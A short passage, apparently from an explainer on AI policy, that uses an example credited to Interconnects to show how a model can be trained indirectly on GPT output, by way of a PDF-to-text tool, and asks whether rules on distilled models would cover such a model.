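The chain can also be longer than one teacher and one student. Interconnects gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model's output to train a small program that converts PDF files into clean text. The developer then runs the program on a large collection of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the result. The new model isn't trained directly on GPT's output, so a rule on distilled models would have to specify whether it counts as one.
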